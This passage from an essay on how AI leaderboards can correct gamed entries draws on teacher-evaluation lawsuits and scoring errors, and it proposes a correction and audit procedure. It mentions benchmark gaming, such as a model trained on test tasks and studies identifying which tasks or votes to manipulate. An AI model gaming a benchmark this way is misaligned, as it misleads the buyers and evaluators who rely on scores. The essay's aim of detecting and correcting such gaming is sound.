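In *Matter of Lederman v King*, Justice Roger McDonough (2016) found the score arbitrary and capricious and set it aside. He gave five reasons, including the unexplained fall and evidence of bias against teachers with very strong or very weak pupils. He found it most telling that the state had fixed in advance how many teachers would get each rating. Every year 7% had to be rated "ineffective", however much the state's pupils improved.

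Fixed quotas also make gaming more harmful to honest teachers. Suppose a state must rate 70 of its 1,000 teachers ineffective. If 20 of those 70 cheat to raise their pupils' scores and escape the bottom group, 20 honest teachers take their places. An AI evaluator that drops the lowest-ranked tenth of its models every year would cause the same harm.

Education Week (2016) reported that this was apparently the first time a court had sided with a teacher in a case over evaluation methods, but that the ruling's reach was limited. The judge didn't rule on the method as a whole, because New York had in the meantime suspended the use of these scores and created an appeal procedure. He also refused to unseal confidential data that Lederman's lawyer wanted, because he wasn't persuaded it was necessary. Lederman could challenge the quotas without those data because the percentages were publicly known,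 but she would have needed much more information to show that her score had been miscalculated.

### What private leaderboards owe their entrants

The constitutional duty in the Houston case binds public bodies. A company or university that runs an AI leaderboard owes its entrants only what it has promised in a contract or policy, or what some other law requires. A public agency that chose suppliers by benchmark score might owe them more, depending on the country and its procurement rules.

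Singh and colleagues' dispute with Arena shows how an entrant proceeds without such rights. After they submitted their model Aya Expanse, it seemed to them to appear less often than larger companies' models. They asked Arena about this in November 2024 and learned during the discussions that some developers were privately testing several variants. Arena published a policy the following month, which they believe was partly a response to their questions. They still saw differences, so they began the study of Arena's votes described earlier, which a small developer without a research team could hardly have done.

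The practical problem is the same as in Houston, whatever the law requires. A developer needs its rivals' results to check its own win rate, and it must be able to change those results and recalculate to tell whether a rival's gaming lowered that rate. But one of Houston's excuses, that the district would have had to pay SAS for a new analysis, is much weaker for AI because a leaderboard's operator can usually recalculate a table at little cost. If correcting one entry would change everyone's score, the operator has more reason to recalculate them all. Rerunning a model to get a result without gaming can still be expensive.

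### Decisions based on a wrong score

Correcting a score doesn't undo what people did because of the old one. This was the main difficulty after Mathematica's error in Washington's teacher ratings for 2012–13. The Chicago Reporter's *Mistakes made with teacher evaluation scores, CPS admits* traces the error to a typo in a long string of computer code. Independent programmers Mathematica had paid to read the code line by line missed it. The company found the mistake in a routine check in November 2013, after the district had already issued ratings, bonuses and dismissal notices.

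One of the 22 teachers rated too low had lost their job. The district offered to take the teacher back with pay from the start of the school year, and later reinstated them. Three others had each missed a $15,000 bonus. The scores changed only slightly, and value-added counted for only 35% of a rating, but small changes had large consequences for teachers near a cutoff.

The other 22 teachers had ratings that were too high. The district let them keep their ratings and any bonuses. Jason Kamras, the district's head of personnel, told the union in a letter that these teachers "will not be informed"; HuffPost's *Minor Glitch Leads To Major Criticism Of Michelle Rhee's Signature Initiative* reproduces the letter. It is fair to let people keep money they accepted in good faith, but the secrecy left false scores in the record. An accurate score the next year would have looked like a decline for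 any of these teachers.

An AI leaderboard can't protect everyone's place in this way, because moving one model up moves another down. It can correct the published scores without undoing the benefits developers have already gained from the old ones. A developer that won a contract partly because of someone else's gaming has done nothing wrong, and the buyer may have good reasons to keep to it. But the buyer needs to know about the correction before renewing the contract.

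The district at first said the error affected 44 of its 4,000 teachers, or about 1%. Ujifusa (2013), in *D.C. Schools Disclose Errors in Teacher Evaluations; Union Wants Answers*, later added that these 44 were 10% of the teachers who had value-added scores. The union asked for the names of those affected, the cause of the error, and how and when the district had learned of it. Any public notice of a correction should include most of this, though the names should probably go only to the people concerned and their representatives.

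Kamras also wrote that the district had "made no mistakes", because the error was Mathematica's. The commentator Rick Hess, in Education Next's *Quick Thoughts on the Screwed Up DC IMPACT Ratings*, praised the district for admitting the problem and cleaning it up. The district did act quickly for the teachers with low ratings, but it had dismissed the teacher, so it couldn't pass all the responsibility to a contractor. Similarly, a company that rejects a model because of a score on someone else's leaderboard can't pass all the responsibility to whoever runs the leaderboard.

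Two cases in New York State show what a wider correction involves. Education Week's *Computer Glitch Throws Off New York Principals' Scores* (2016) reports that the state ordered new scores for thousands of principals and schools after an error that affected only about 200 educators, most by no more than one point. In Buffalo, a contractor's mistake lowered the ratings of 45% of the city's teachers, each of whom was to receive a letter with the corrected rating, according to Education Week's *Buffalo Teacher Evaluations Scored Incorrectly* (2015).

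### A procedure for correcting a leaderboard

An evaluator that discovers a gamed entry could proceed like this:

1. Keep a dated copy of every published table, together with the scoring code, the results and the models' answers behind it. This has to begin before anything goes wrong.
2. Mark the suspect entry as under review and remove its rank, without accusing the developer of anything. Label the rest of the table provisional.
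3. Get an honest result for the entry, for instance from a clean version of the model or a rerun with the shortcut closed. If that is impossible, use a range of plausible results.
4. Recalculate every entrant's score with the same code as before, so that the corrected results are the only thing that changes.
5. Publish the old and new scores side by side, with the reason for the change and the number of entrants it affected.
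6. Tell the developers whose scores or order changed, and tell the buyers, funders and journalists known to have used the old table. Ask them to reconsider any decision that was close.

The earlier five-task example shows why the evaluator shouldn't stop after removing the suspect entry. G had trained on two of the tasks, and the table gives the mean win rates at each stage.

| Model | Published | With G removed | With honest results for G |
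|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| G | 0.6 | – | 0.4 |

Removing G leaves B ahead of A, and A comes first only when G's honest results are used. B's win rate is the same in the corrected and published tables, so a notice that listed only changed scores would omit B. But buyers who preferred B to A need to know about the correction.

Scores also change through routine updates. Tennessee recalculated its teachers' scores every year from the latest five years of tests, and the plaintiffs in *Trout* complained that a score could change after a district had acted on it. A vote leaderboard also recalculates its scores whenever it adds new votes. Readers can't tell a correction from a routine update unless the evaluator records corrections separately. Buyers should note the date of the table they used.

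An entrant must also be able to start the procedure. Tennessee's teachers could question only their own data, and the panel that heard Sarah Wysocki's appeal refused to look into cheating at another school. Neither limit works when scores depend on other entrants. A developer should be able to question a rival's results if it has specific evidence, such as a suspicious transcript or an unusually large drop on new questions. The evaluator can first calculate whether the suspected gaming could have changed the developer's score or its rank relative to another honest model. If not, the complaint may still matter for displacement, but the evaluator doesn't have to recalculate the other scores.

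Some developers would use complaints to damage competitors, so the evaluator should keep a complaint private until it has checked the evidence. Any deadline for complaining should run from the day the developer could have learned of the problem. Trout's deadline passed before she knew there was anything to complain about, and a developer may not hear of a rival's gaming until months after the scores are published.

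### What entrants need to see

The more an evaluator publishes, the more entrants can check, but some of that material also helps them tune their models to the test. Entrants can check the arithmetic without seeing the questions, which reduces the conflict.

| What the evaluator releases | What an entrant can check | How it could help with gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule and code | Whether its score depends on other entrants | Shows which kinds of gaming would pay |
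| Every entrant's result on every task, or the outcome of every vote | The whole calculation, and the effect of any one entrant | Shows which tasks or contests could change a rank most cheaply |
| The entrant's own answers and marks | The marking of its own entry | Reveals some of the questions and correct answers |
| All questions and all answers | Everything above, plus faulty questions and suspicious answers from rivals | Provides training material |

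With the code and the full table of results, a developer can reproduce its score and run the leave-one-out test without seeing the questions. But published results can also help people game a benchmark. Gordienko and colleagues used this kind of table to work out which tasks a cheat should train on, and Oyarhoseini and colleagues used vote records to find the few votes that would change a ranking. The risk seems worth taking for a benchmark with secret questions, because someone who knows which tasks to game still needs material to train on. It is greater for votes, because an attacker could immediately aim false votes at the right pairs. Delaying the release of votes by a few weeks would make such an attack harder to plan.

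Secrecy also gives questions only limited protection, because they have to be sent to the models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the questions that users typed into Arena, while 41 fully open-source models together had received less than a tenth. So the developers best able to train on Arena's questions already had the most of them. Publishing more would help smaller developers catch up and check their scores, but it would also give every developer more material for tuning. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

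### Three ways to check a score without publishing the test

The simplest compromise is for the evaluator to publish the questions and answers after replacing them. But if it replaces them every three months, an honest developer with a wrong score may wait that long to prove the error, and by then buyers may have moved on to newer models. Delayed release doesn't help with a fixed private test, because the evaluator never retires the questions.

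Sealed access is faster. An auditor sees the questions, answers and code under a confidentiality agreement, and reports only the findings. This would suit a dispute between two developers, since neither has to see the other's data. Partial access may not be enough to reproduce a score. Even Rothstein's wasn't in the Houston case, so an auditor's report should list what the auditor could and couldn't examine. The entrants also have to trust the auditor, so the evaluator and the largest developers shouldn't be the only ones who choose and pay the auditor.

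In an independent recomputation, a second team writes its own program from the published scoring rule and runs it on the full results. This is a stronger check than reading the original code. The programmers who read Mathematica's code missed the typo, but a separately written program would probably have produced different scores for the affected teachers, and someone would have asked about the discrepancy. AI leaderboards have small tables, so recomputing them should take little work. The check works only if the published rule is complete, including how the evaluator handles ties, missing results and withdrawn models.

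Recomputing scores from the recorded results can't reveal which answers were wrongly marked or gamed. Someone has to check the answers themselves. If an evaluator deletes transcripts to save space, an honest developer loses the only evidence it could use to defend itself or show that a rival cheated.

For most benchmarks, it is probably best to publish the code and the results by task immediately, give an auditor sealed access if there is a dispute, and release the questions once they are retired. It is also worth having someone independent recompute a score before using it to make a decision that is expensive or hard to reverse. Where none of this is possible, a buyer can borrow the rule from the Houston settlement and not reject a model solely because of a score its developer cannot check.
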